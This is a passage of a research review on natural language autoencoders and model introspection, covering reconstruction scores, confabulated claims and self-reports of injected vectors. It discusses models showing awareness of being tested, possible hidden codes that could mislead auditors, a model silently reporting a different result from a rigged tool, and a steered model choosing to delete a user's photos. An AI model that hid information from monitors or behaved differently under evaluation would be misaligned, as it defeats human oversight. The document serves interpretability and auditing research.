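4. A clause about what the state does either leaves the rebuilt vector where it was or moves it. The score depends on where the vector ends up, and not on whether the clause is true.
5. A high score therefore supports the part of a description that identifies the state, but not the part that says what the state does.

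In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the vector. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

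Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found that features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would have failed if the features had played no part in the answer, so the experiment could have refuted the explanation. A reconstruction score can't refute an explanation in this way. A reconstructor might rebuild the same vector from "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State", since both refer to Texas, but only the first phrase shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

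The first two steps are a definition and a fact about the training objective. The fourth is correct in principle, but it doesn't establish how often true claims bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original than false ones do. If they nearly always did, a good score would be decent evidence of truth, though not a guarantee. Experiments can measure how strongly truth and closeness are related.

### Which claims tend to be true

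Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims it could check against the text. Claims about themes, such as that a text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims that named a person or quoted a phrase. Another group reported that the text supported 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. So about three in four details were confabulated, although most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

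Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims were more likely to be true when they recurred across tokens. They described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had already appeared at earlier ones. The result makes sense if a text's topic stays in the activations from one token to the next, while the verbalizer makes up a new name each time. But as with repeated samples from an activation oracle, repetition can't reveal an error that the verbalizer makes every time.

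The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and test the resulting hypotheses by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. These mentions led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. In another case, a tool was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this.

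Šekrst and Geld accept these cases but object that the method works only where there is another way to check. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, for example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues approached this question indirectly, counting a transcript as showing awareness if any of 50 descriptions referred to a test. The rate was 4% for transcripts from real coding sessions and exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model toward the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

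Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would react in the same way. The results do show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use, but none of the experiments checks whether the model has a belief about being tested.

### Deleting and changing claims

If the reconstructor relied mainly on true claims, deleting a true claim should increase reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from the descriptions and measured the change in error. On average, deleting a true claim did increase the error more, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. But the effect varied so much between transcripts that they call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

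The toy example shows why such a check can fail. Deleting the false claim "in Egypt" from "a gale in Egypt" leaves the reconstructor without the temperature and raises the squared error from 0 to 9. Deleting the true claim "a gale" raises it only to 1, so by this measure the false claim matters nine times as much.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the experiment supports their view. If the score measured truth, they write, it would not matter whether a false claim was related to the text. In their view, the reconstructor responds to closeness, and true claims about a text are the closest ones on average. They also point out that the false-claim rate stayed roughly flat during training, which is hard to explain if training pushes the verbalizer toward the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they would have expected the rate to fall. All the deleted claims were also about the input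 text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's own processing.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a similar test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It changes each important claim instead of deleting it, then checks whether the reconstruction depends on the change. The reconstruction did so for only about 2% of the specific claims. This is compatible with the deletion results, because true claims can matter slightly more on average than false ones even if few individual claims have a measurable effect.

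Šekrst and Geld propose using the NLA itself to filter claims. An auditor edits the clause describing what a state does and runs the reconstructor on both versions. If the vector stays the same, the score doesn't support the clause, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If the vector changes, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two vectors and checks whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. If the 2% figure is typical, most specific claims would fail the first stage. A claim that passed both stages could still be wrong about the kind of state involved, because the model might respond to the added vector as it would to an extra instruction in the prompt.

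### Finding the right activation and finding the right claim

An NLA can be excellent at identifying activations. Chalnev had his cycle-consistent oracles, described earlier, describe and rebuild 1,000 activations, then looked for the original closest to each reconstruction. The closest original was the right one in 95.7% of cases, and the right one was among the five closest in 99.1%. Picking one of 1,000 options takes only about 10 bits, so even a very lossy description can contain enough information to do it. Denamganaï notes that Chalnev took the result mainly as confirmation that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good.

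Denamganaï calls this ability identification and compares it with discrimination, the ability an auditor needs to tell a true claim about an activation from a false one. Training an NLA involves only one activation and one description at a time, so a description never has to rule out a false alternative.

He tested both abilities on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using one activation near the end of each of 40 real chat conversations. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into a vector, and he picked the candidate whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to the original activation. This test is easier than a human auditor's task, because an auditor can't compare a text with the activation and hasn't trained alongside the verbalizer.

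The identification test compared each conversation's own description with descriptions of eight other conversations. The discrimination test compared it with edited copies of itself. Another model altered one claim in each copy and left 96% to 98% of the wording unchanged. One edit, for instance, changed the topic of the user's question from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. Denamganaï kept only the copies that a validated judge model confirmed had changed in meaning, which left 35 conversations. As a control, he swapped single words without trying to make any claim false.

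| Rival description | How often the original won | Average increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) | 23.86° |
| Same description with one claim altered | 60.2% | 0.06° |
| Same description with one word swapped | 48.0% to 50.9% | 0.05° |

The result for altered claims has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, and its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes chance. The original won between 56% and 64% of the time, whether one, two or four claims were altered. Denamganaï still thinks there is a weak signal of truth, because altered claims lost more often than swapped words in every comparison. Only one of the three differences was statistically significant. He had predicted the opposite, that fluent false claims would be harder to reject than clumsy swaps.

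The reconstructor could still use the edited descriptions. When matching descriptions to the 40 activations, it was right 94.9% of the time with the edited versions and 95.0% with the originals. It could identify which conversation a description belonged to, but was barely sensitive to one false claim in it.

The angles in the table help explain this. A reconstruction from an unedited description was already about 22° away from the true activation. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by only 1.6°, almost at right angles to this error. Pythagoras' theorem is accurate enough for angles of this size, and it gives a new error of √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06°, an increase of about 0.06°. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78° on average, about 30 times as much as a false claim in nearly the same words.

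Denamganaï conjectures that this holds more generally for edits that change only a small share w of a text:

share of wins ≤ ½ + C · L · w / (σ√(2π))

Here L limits how far the rebuilt vector can turn for a given amount of changed text, σ is the random variation in scores between conversations, and C is a constant. With w at about 0.02, the bound is close to one half unless the reconstructor is very sensitive to small changes. He has not proved the bound, which assumes that the variation is Gaussian.

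Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original description is true and doesn't check the claims he alters. This is an important weakness because released NLAs make many false claims, so some comparisons were probably between two false statements, where there is no right answer. If only three in ten of the original claims were true, and the reconstructor succeeded on half of the other comparisons, it would have had to succeed on 84% of the true ones to reach the same 60.2% overall. It might therefore distinguish true claims from false ones much better than the result suggests.

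The rebuilt vectors may also contain the signal in a form that cosine similarity misses. Denamganaï trained a more flexible probe on the reconstructor's output to separate original descriptions from ones with superficial changes. The probe succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for cosine similarity. He has not yet tried it on the altered claims.

He studied only one NLA, at one token position, and only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation. He also didn't test how well a model does when it reads the conversation instead of the activation. The discrimination result doesn't extend to claims about what the model plans or intends, which are the claims an auditor most needs to check. The model might represent an intention more or less distinctly than a detail of its input.

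### Tests for a hidden code

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could develop a code in which ordinary sentences carry information that people can't see. For instance, the verbalizer might indicate the language of a text by the order of its paragraphs. To look for such codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, changing their form but keeping their meaning. Each change lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

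Two other changes lowered FVE substantially: rewriting the description so that it no longer contradicted itself, and condensing it to two or three sentences. Both remove content, so FVE would fall even without a hidden code. But the contradictory claims evidently helped the reconstructor, although they can't all have been true.

Denamganaï measured the same kind of damage on a scale where 0 means that the rebuilt vector doesn't move and 1 means that it moves as far as the vector for a different conversation. Paraphrases by another model typically scored 0.021, while shuffling the words scored 0.152, so the reconstructor relies partly on word order. However, 5% of the paraphrases scored above 0.25, and he found no way to recognise them by reading the text. The other model's paraphrases did somewhat more damage than the verbalizer's own word substitutions, so the verbalizer and reconstructor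 may share a few conventions that the other model doesn't follow.

More evidence against a private code comes from Anurin, whose results Denamganaï summarises. Anurin found that one model's reconstructor could still use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, which would not have been possible if the descriptions were in a code known only to one pair. Switching models lost the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

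These tests detect codes that depend on a description's form, but not codes made of false statements. "A gale in Egypt" becomes "une tempête en Égypte" in French, and a reconstructor that handles French can still decode "Égypte" as heat. The description passes the test even though it misleads a human reader.

### Starting from true and false summaries

The strongest evidence that false statements can identify an activation comes from the group that retrained Qwen2.5-7B's NLA with altered warm-start summaries. Starting from false summaries hardly lowered the final FVE. The group also had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judge how many were plausible, given the text.

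| Warm-start summaries | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

Reinforcement learning made the false version slightly more plausible, but it cut the ordinary version's share of plausible claims by almost two thirds. After training, the ordinary version still made about ten times as many plausible claims as the false one, and FVE hardly reflected the difference. Denamganaï points out that the group didn't check how reliable the judge was, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

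In a quick follow-up, the group trained a verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the source text instead of summarising it. The reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when it received the exact quotation. But the verbalizer was bad at recovering the words, and the round trip reached only 0.19 after the warm start. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67, but by then the verbalizer was inventing passages in roughly the right style, often with the correct last word. For a text about a television network and a dishonest web developer, it wrote about a client looking for a new developer.

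The group suggests two explanations, which could both be true. The few true parts may be enough to reconstruct the activation, since earlier work on these NLAs found that removing the paragraph about the last token ruined the reconstruction, while removing the rest barely affected it. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns, as the invented countries do in the toy example.

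These results come from a small model and a small training set. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was right far more often in its claims about the text, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the decline in plausibility may not occur in larger models.

### Where better reconstruction stops helping

A description can also become less useful without becoming less true if it stops mentioning what an auditor wants to know. This happened in the tests by Bazzani and Mossing, where scores on mathematics and historical period fell after the first 100 steps. These trends are averages over 12 training runs, three for each of four versions of the NLA. Over the same steps, scores for secret words and added concepts kept rising, while scores for misleading hints and the age of blog authors stayed about the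 same.

For the mathematics test, Qwen3-8B had to answer 4,913 problems without writing out any steps. The NLA wrote five descriptions of the activation just before each answer, and a judge decided whether any of them mentioned a plausible method, such as a particular theorem. The judge couldn't know which method Qwen had used, so the score doesn't measure how often the descriptions named the right one.

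Bazzani and Mossing consider three reasons a score might not improve. The activation may not contain the information, which would fit the flat score for misleading hints. The information may be there but contribute too little to reconstruction, which would explain the falling scores. Or the verbalizer may still be learning to report it, as the rising scores for secret words suggest.

Other results also show that FVE is a poor guide to when to stop training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that as training went on, their descriptions became more informative on tests with known answers, but the quality of the writing steadily declined. Some of the gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one classification test. According to Denamganaï's summary, Anurin found that reinforcement learning raised FVE, while the descriptions' success at revealing behaviours that researchers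 had trained into a model fell or fluctuated.

### Rewarding the verbalizer for true claims

If reconstruction doesn't reward truth, training could reward it separately. Bazzani and Mossing first penalised false claims throughout training. The verbalizer then made fewer, but mainly because its descriptions became vague and hedged.

One test text announced a university event at which the Korean Language Program hoped to raise awareness of something, but the text ended before saying what. The ordinary NLA placed the event at two universities that the text didn't mention and added students from China. The NLA with the penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", with "Korean language or cultural participation". This description is much closer to the truth, but it would fit many other texts.

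Denamganaï measures how much a true claim conveys by the share μ of all activations that it fits. The claim carries −log₂ μ bits, so one that fits one activation in a thousand carries about 10 bits, and one that fits half of them carries 1 bit. A penalty for falsehood makes it safer to write claims that fit more activations, which carry fewer bits.

Bazzani and Mossing got better results by adding the reward only at the end, for 50 steps after the usual 500. A judge model read the source text and four continuations that the target model might write, and gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. Training then used

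reward = reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

with β = 0.0213, so the judge could raise or lower the reward by at most 0.0213. This was enough to account for about half of the variation in the total reward. The instructions told the judge to give almost no credit for statements that were true but empty.

The share of correct claims about the text rose substantially, while a separate rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Among the other tests, results clearly worsened only on the one for concepts that the researchers had added to the activation. The judge could check only claims about the source text and its likely continuation. It was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, so the verbalizer's reward did not depend on whether those claims were true or made up.

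## Quantities that are encoded but missing from the words

An activation can encode a quantity precisely even when a description of the activation omits it. Researchers can measure this gap by comparing what a linear probe reads from the activations with the model's output. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) did this in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, using questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models they tested made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, but many when the notations differed.

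### Numbers that a probe can compare

Yuchi and colleagues generated 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits and wrote one number of each pair in scientific notation. They fitted a probe to predict each number's logarithm from the activation at its last token. For Mistral-7B, the probe on the best layer had an R² above 0.998 (R² is the FVE of a single quantity). The median error was 2.3%, so half the time such a probe would read 570 as between 557 and 583.

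This accuracy depends on the fixed format of the questions. On numbers from scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%. An error of that size would turn 570 into about 479 or 679. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent along different directions. Even within the artificial data, a probe fitted only to ordinary decimals reached an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation.

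They fitted another probe to the last token of the question, to predict which number is larger. It did better than comparing the two estimated magnitudes, which was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. The activation therefore seems to contain the result of a comparison as well as the two sizes. The models' spoken answers, given after one worked example, were much worse:

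| Model | Probe | Spoken answer | Spoken, after fine-tuning | Spoken, after fine-tuning with a probe term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
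| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

Mistral almost always named the second number, so its answers carried almost no information about which was larger. A probe on its activations extracted about 0.78 of the 1 bit available, if the probe's errors were equally common in both directions. Llama-2 named the number in the same position as the correct answer in the worked example. Swapping the numbers in that example made Llama-2 name the number in the other position every time.

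The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because the probe was trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, while the models saw only one example before answering in words. Fine-tuning the models on the same 8,000 pairs shrank the average gap from 39 percentage points to 5, so most of the gap comes from a lack of training on the task. More examples in the prompt also helped, but even with five, the small models were near chance on numbers within 7% of each other. GPT-4.1 answered 94% correctly overall, but only 75% to 85% on those close pairs.

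The last column adds a second term to the training loss:

L = L_words + 0.02 · L_probe

L_probe is low when a linear probe on a late layer can identify the larger number, so this term trains the model to represent the comparison more clearly. On average, it removed 38% of the remaining errors, though it made Llama-3.1 slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that better representations lead to better answers. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether altering a trained model's representations changes its answers, so it is still unclear whether the model uses the direction the probe reads.

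### Asking a model to rate its own state

A reader can tell from the text which of two numbers is larger, but not how strong a model's internal state is. The simplest way to get that strength in words is to ask for a rating. A digit from 0 to 9 can carry up to 3.3 bits, compared with at most 2.3 bits for a choice among five adverbs.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested such ratings on eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, the researchers asked how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the model was, then removed the question so that it couldn't affect later turns. Instead of taking the digit that the model wrote, they averaged all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities:

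rating = Σ d · p(d), for d from 0 to 9

This keeps information that would be lost by reducing the probabilities to one token. For each state, they also built a probe from the difference between activations under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. Steering along the probe directions changed the models' behaviour in the expected way, as rated by an independent judge model.

The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading of the response before the question. Over the ten turns, the average ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell. Within turns, a probe reading one standard deviation higher went with a rating only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. When the probe was read at the token where the model starts its answer, the rating was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations higher. Among the combinations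 of model and state with a significant positive association, the probe explained 13.6% of the rating's variance at that token, compared with 2.0% before the question.

Martorell and Bianchi checked whether the position of the token explains the difference. They read the same probe at the start of the model's next reply when the user continued the conversation instead of asking for a rating. The association with the rating was again close to zero. Asking for a rating shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at that position. Asking about the length of the last response shifted it just as far, which suggests that almost any question changes what the researcher is trying to measure.

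Steering along the probe's direction changed the ratings, so the models use these directions to some extent. Ratings were 0.9 to 2.1 points higher on average with a push towards the state than with an equal push away from it. But a rating was most closely associated with its own state's probe, out of the four, in only 9 of 32 cases, and chance would give 8. A finer comparison slightly favoured the right probe. Neither this slight advantage nor the link to the state before the question improved with model size.

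A verbalizer avoids one of these problems because it describes an activation the target model has already computed, without adding a question to the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested lets it draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and that the answer is useful only if the model is honest.

### Reporting activity along a chosen direction

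Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can report how active a direction is when the direction has no name. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe the procedure and add controls:

1. Run the model on short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, and record the activations.
2. Choose a direction, either from a probe for ethical violations or from a principal component, a direction along which the activations vary strongly.
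3. Compute each activation's product with the direction, and sort the results into a high and a low group.
4. Show the model a list of sentences labelled with their groups, and ask for the label of a new sentence.

Models do this well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues read as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues show that the text alone may be enough to predict the labels. Probes they fitted to the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels derived from a principal component at least as well as the model did. They also shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the probe that defines the direction. The resulting direction is arbitrary but still sorts the activations into two groups, so a model with access to its activations could learn the new labels. On these labels, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common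 label.

Even a perfect score would show little about how active the direction is, because a label with two values carries at most one bit of that information.

### Reporting an injected vector

Researchers can also know the right answer by adding a vector to the model's activations themselves. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) did this with vectors for 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought", and asked whether they detected one and what it was about.

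At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of trials and Llama in 32%. Neither model reported one in the control trials, which had no injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of trials, and Llama in at most 13%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" three times out of four, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly but mostly guess its content.

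Singh and colleagues doubt that the models recognise an injection as such. They added trials in which they pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without changing its activations. Four open models often classified these prompted trials as injections too, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

Some of the information that an injection occurred is lost before the model answers. In trials where the models denied noticing anything, Lederman and Mahowald converted the middle layers' activations directly into token scores. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the last layers lowered it again.

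Lederman and Mahowald varied the strength of the injected vectors but didn't ask the models to estimate it, and no experiment found so far has done so. The closest evidence comes from Martorell and Bianchi, whose steering moved the ratings a point or two in the right direction. But they compared only three strengths, one of them zero, and asked about a mood rather than the strength of the steering.

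### A state that changes behaviour but not the report

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) provides the strongest case of a decodable state that models don't report. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added it to the activations of Llama and Qwen models while they read a neutral task and wrote an answer. The added vector was 0.3 to 1.5 times as long as a typical activation. He then asked the models whether anything had changed and offered five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, or nothing.

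Steering also changes what a model writes, and the model might infer its state from that text. Ferrara therefore ran each question again with the same altered answer in the conversation but no added vector. He also tried random directions that disrupted the output as much as the pain direction did. In the three smaller configurations, he tested 108 combinations of emotion, model, wording and strength, with 120 trials each. In 106 of them, whenever the model named the injected emotion with the vector present, it also named it with the text alone. The other two had one exception each. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 steered trials.

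A linear probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when only the altered text was present. The state also affected decisions. Given a choice between deleting a user's photos and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B chose deletion at least 80% of the time with the pain direction added, but at most 29% with the sadness direction.

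"Pain" may not be the best label for this direction, since Llama wrote about guilt and worthlessness when the vector was active, and never about physical pain. But a poor label can't explain most of the result, because the models usually reported that nothing had changed. Keeping the vector active during the question made little difference at 0.6 times the typical length, where pain appeared in at most 1.9% of reports. At 1.5 times, Llama named pain in 38% of reports, but it also found pain in 38% of neutral passages written by someone else, so the vector was probably just biasing everything it wrote.

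Ferrara then trained a small add-on for each model, using 80 tasks in which the text was identical and only the vector differed. With the add-on, the smaller models named the injected state correctly in all 40 new tasks. Without it, they had never named an emotion on the same material. But when he injected directions that hadn't been part of the training, Llama named none of them and Qwen at most 6%. The models reported nothing for many of the new states and mistook most of the rest for a similar state from the training. The add-on had apparently learned to match a few directions to words, not to describe directions in general.

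### Answers worked out in advance

Descriptions by natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do sometimes contain exact numbers. When the rigged calculator returned 492, they indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 had computed 491 before it called the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each sparse autoencoder feature affects an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the 91 feature had the stronger effect.

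The graph confirms the parts of the descriptions that matter for the explanation, the last two digits and the order of events, but not every word. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the conflict there and hadn't planned to deceive.

A whole number that a model is about to write should be the easiest kind of quantity to verbalize, since the model is already preparing to say it. Intermediate results are harder to find. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro can add the atomic number of uranium (92) to the age at which Euler died (76) without writing any steps. Each model gave the correct answer, 168, in 128 out of 128 attempts, and the output contains neither 92 nor 76.

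Researchers have tested whether NLAs reveal such steps. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B about 900 competition problems for school pupils and had the models answer immediately. They used the released NLAs to describe the activation just before the answer, and graders compared each description with the problem and the model's output.

The best descriptions contained parts of the calculation. One problem asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the description of Gemma's activations included the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer 2. For the number of diagonals in an octagon, the description included the general formula and the answer 20, but none of the intermediate values. Most descriptions were less coherent. They often contained the model's answer, but among so many other numbers that a reader could rarely pick it out.

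Descriptions hardly ever explained a wrong answer. Among 763 wrong answers, graders found two where the description pointed reasonably clearly to a specific mistake. In one, the task was to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. According to the description, the model was looking for the smallest Carmichael number, a special kind of composite number, which is 561.

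Editing this description and steering with the difference corrected Gemma's answer, but the controls weaken this evidence for the explanation. Across 65 promising cases, edits made for the problem itself corrected 11 answers, and edits made for a different problem corrected 10. Claude Opus 4.7 also easily guessed the Carmichael mistake from just the problem and the wrong answer.

The team also measured how closely the rebuilt vectors matched the originals on these problems. For Qwen, they were further from the originals than a single well-chosen constant vector would have been. Much of this error was the same for every problem, and once the team corrected for it, more than three quarters of the reconstructions were closer than the constant. The reconstructions could therefore be used to tell one problem from another. But when the researchers changed only the key number in a problem, the reconstructions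 gave almost no indication of which number the problem contained.

One would expect this if changing the topic moves the vector a long way and changing a number moves it only slightly. The comparison differs from the one in Yuchi and colleagues' study, where the magnitude probe read the activation at the number itself. At the last position of a problem, the activation may no longer hold the number in an easily readable form. Qwen's NLA was also clearly the weakest of the three.

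### Direction without degree

Descriptions rarely state how strong something is, so researchers sometimes count how often it comes up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for awareness of being tested, using the rule that one mention in 50 descriptions is enough. They call this rule arbitrary and warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

A short calculation shows how much the number depends on this choice. If each description independently has a probability p of mentioning a test, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

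1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This gives 5% for p = 0.001, 39% for p = 0.01 and 92% for p = 0.05. With p = 0.001, reading 500 positions instead of 50 would raise the rate from 5% to 39% without any change in the model. Descriptions of the same transcript aren't independent, so the real figures will differ, but the rate clearly doesn't measure how strongly the model believes something.

The measure still ranks conditions sensibly. In three evaluations, steering the model more strongly away from the idea of a test lowered the rate further. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how confident the model is. Calibrating it would require knowing the model's degree of belief in some cases, which nobody can observe.

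### Representations that a model is ready to put into words

Some parts of an activation may be easier to put into words than others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the parts that a model is disposed to talk about. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation h affects the vectors at the last layer, at the same position and all later ones. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gives a matrix J for each layer, and

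scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vectors into token scores. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation tends to make the model say it, now or later. The average over prompts is important because it picks out what the model could say in many contexts, and not just what it is about to say in this one.

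Each token has its own direction in this scheme, and the J-space is the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these directions. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it did poorly on complex reasoning that it didn't write down. They conclude that a small set of representations is available for reports and flexible reasoning, while most of the model's features lie outside it. The J-space was meaningful only after roughly the first third of the layers, and it covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

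Even a quantity that the lens finds can appear as an imprecise word. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the output.

Anthropic describes J-space patterns as smaller in magnitude than other representations. If this also holds at the layers that NLAs read, an NLA could lose much of the J-space, which the model reasons with, and still reach a good FVE. Most of the variance that NLA descriptions do recover would also have to lie outside the J-space. A description can therefore let a reconstructor predict parts of an activation that the target model isn't ready to talk about, for example because those parts usually accompany a certain topic.

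Keeping the lens's numbers as well as its words can be useful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, measured how closely activations align with selected token directions and trained a linear classifier on these values to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Averaged over five datasets, its balanced accuracy was 0.75 for Qwen3 and 0.74 for Llama 3.1, about 0.09 above the best other method for each model. The token directions may not explain all of this improvement, because the classifier used many layers and stages of the reasoning, while the ordinary probes in the comparison used a single token.

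### Unverbalizable or only untrained

The experiments on self-reports mostly support a lack of training as the explanation. Accuracy on the number comparisons rose from 57% to 92% after fine-tuning, and Ferrara's models went from never naming an injected emotion to always naming it. In both cases, the information was in the activations and the model's answers could express it, but earlier training had not connected the two. The "yes" that disappears in the last layers of Lederman and Mahowald's models also fits this explanation. However, training may do more than connect existing information to the answers, because it can also change the representation, as it was meant to in the experiment with the probe term.

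Strictly speaking, any quantity that a linear probe can read can be put into words, because a program could run the probe and print the result in a sentence. Three digits take only about 10 bits. Singh and colleagues argue that an accurate report doesn't prove introspection, since a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector's norm exceeds a threshold. A verbalizer should also state quantities nobody selected in advance, which is harder. Ferrara's transfer test is the most direct evidence on whether one can, and the result was poor. However, he trained on only a handful of states, and a verbalizer trained on thousands of directions might generalise better.

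The training objective for NLAs can explain why quantities are missing even if words could express them. Mentioning a number that barely changes the vector adds little reward, and scores on mathematical methods fell during training. The verbalizer also never receives the norm.

Evidence that some content can't be verbalized even with training is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that a model can't describe, but they call it speculative and report no sign that such content hindered their audits. The J-space results show that much of an activation lies outside what a model is disposed to say, but training can change that disposition. A convincing case would need a property that a probe reads reliably from new activations but a verbalizer still can't state after training on the same labels.

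The strength of an injected vector would suit such a test because the researcher knows the right answer exactly. Rescaling the activation wouldn't hide the strength, since adding a vector also changes the activation's direction. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, it turns the activation by 27° when it is half as long and by 45° when it is equally long. Researchers could train a verbalizer to state the strength for some directions, test it on directions it had never received, and compare its answers with those of a probe fitted to each new direction.
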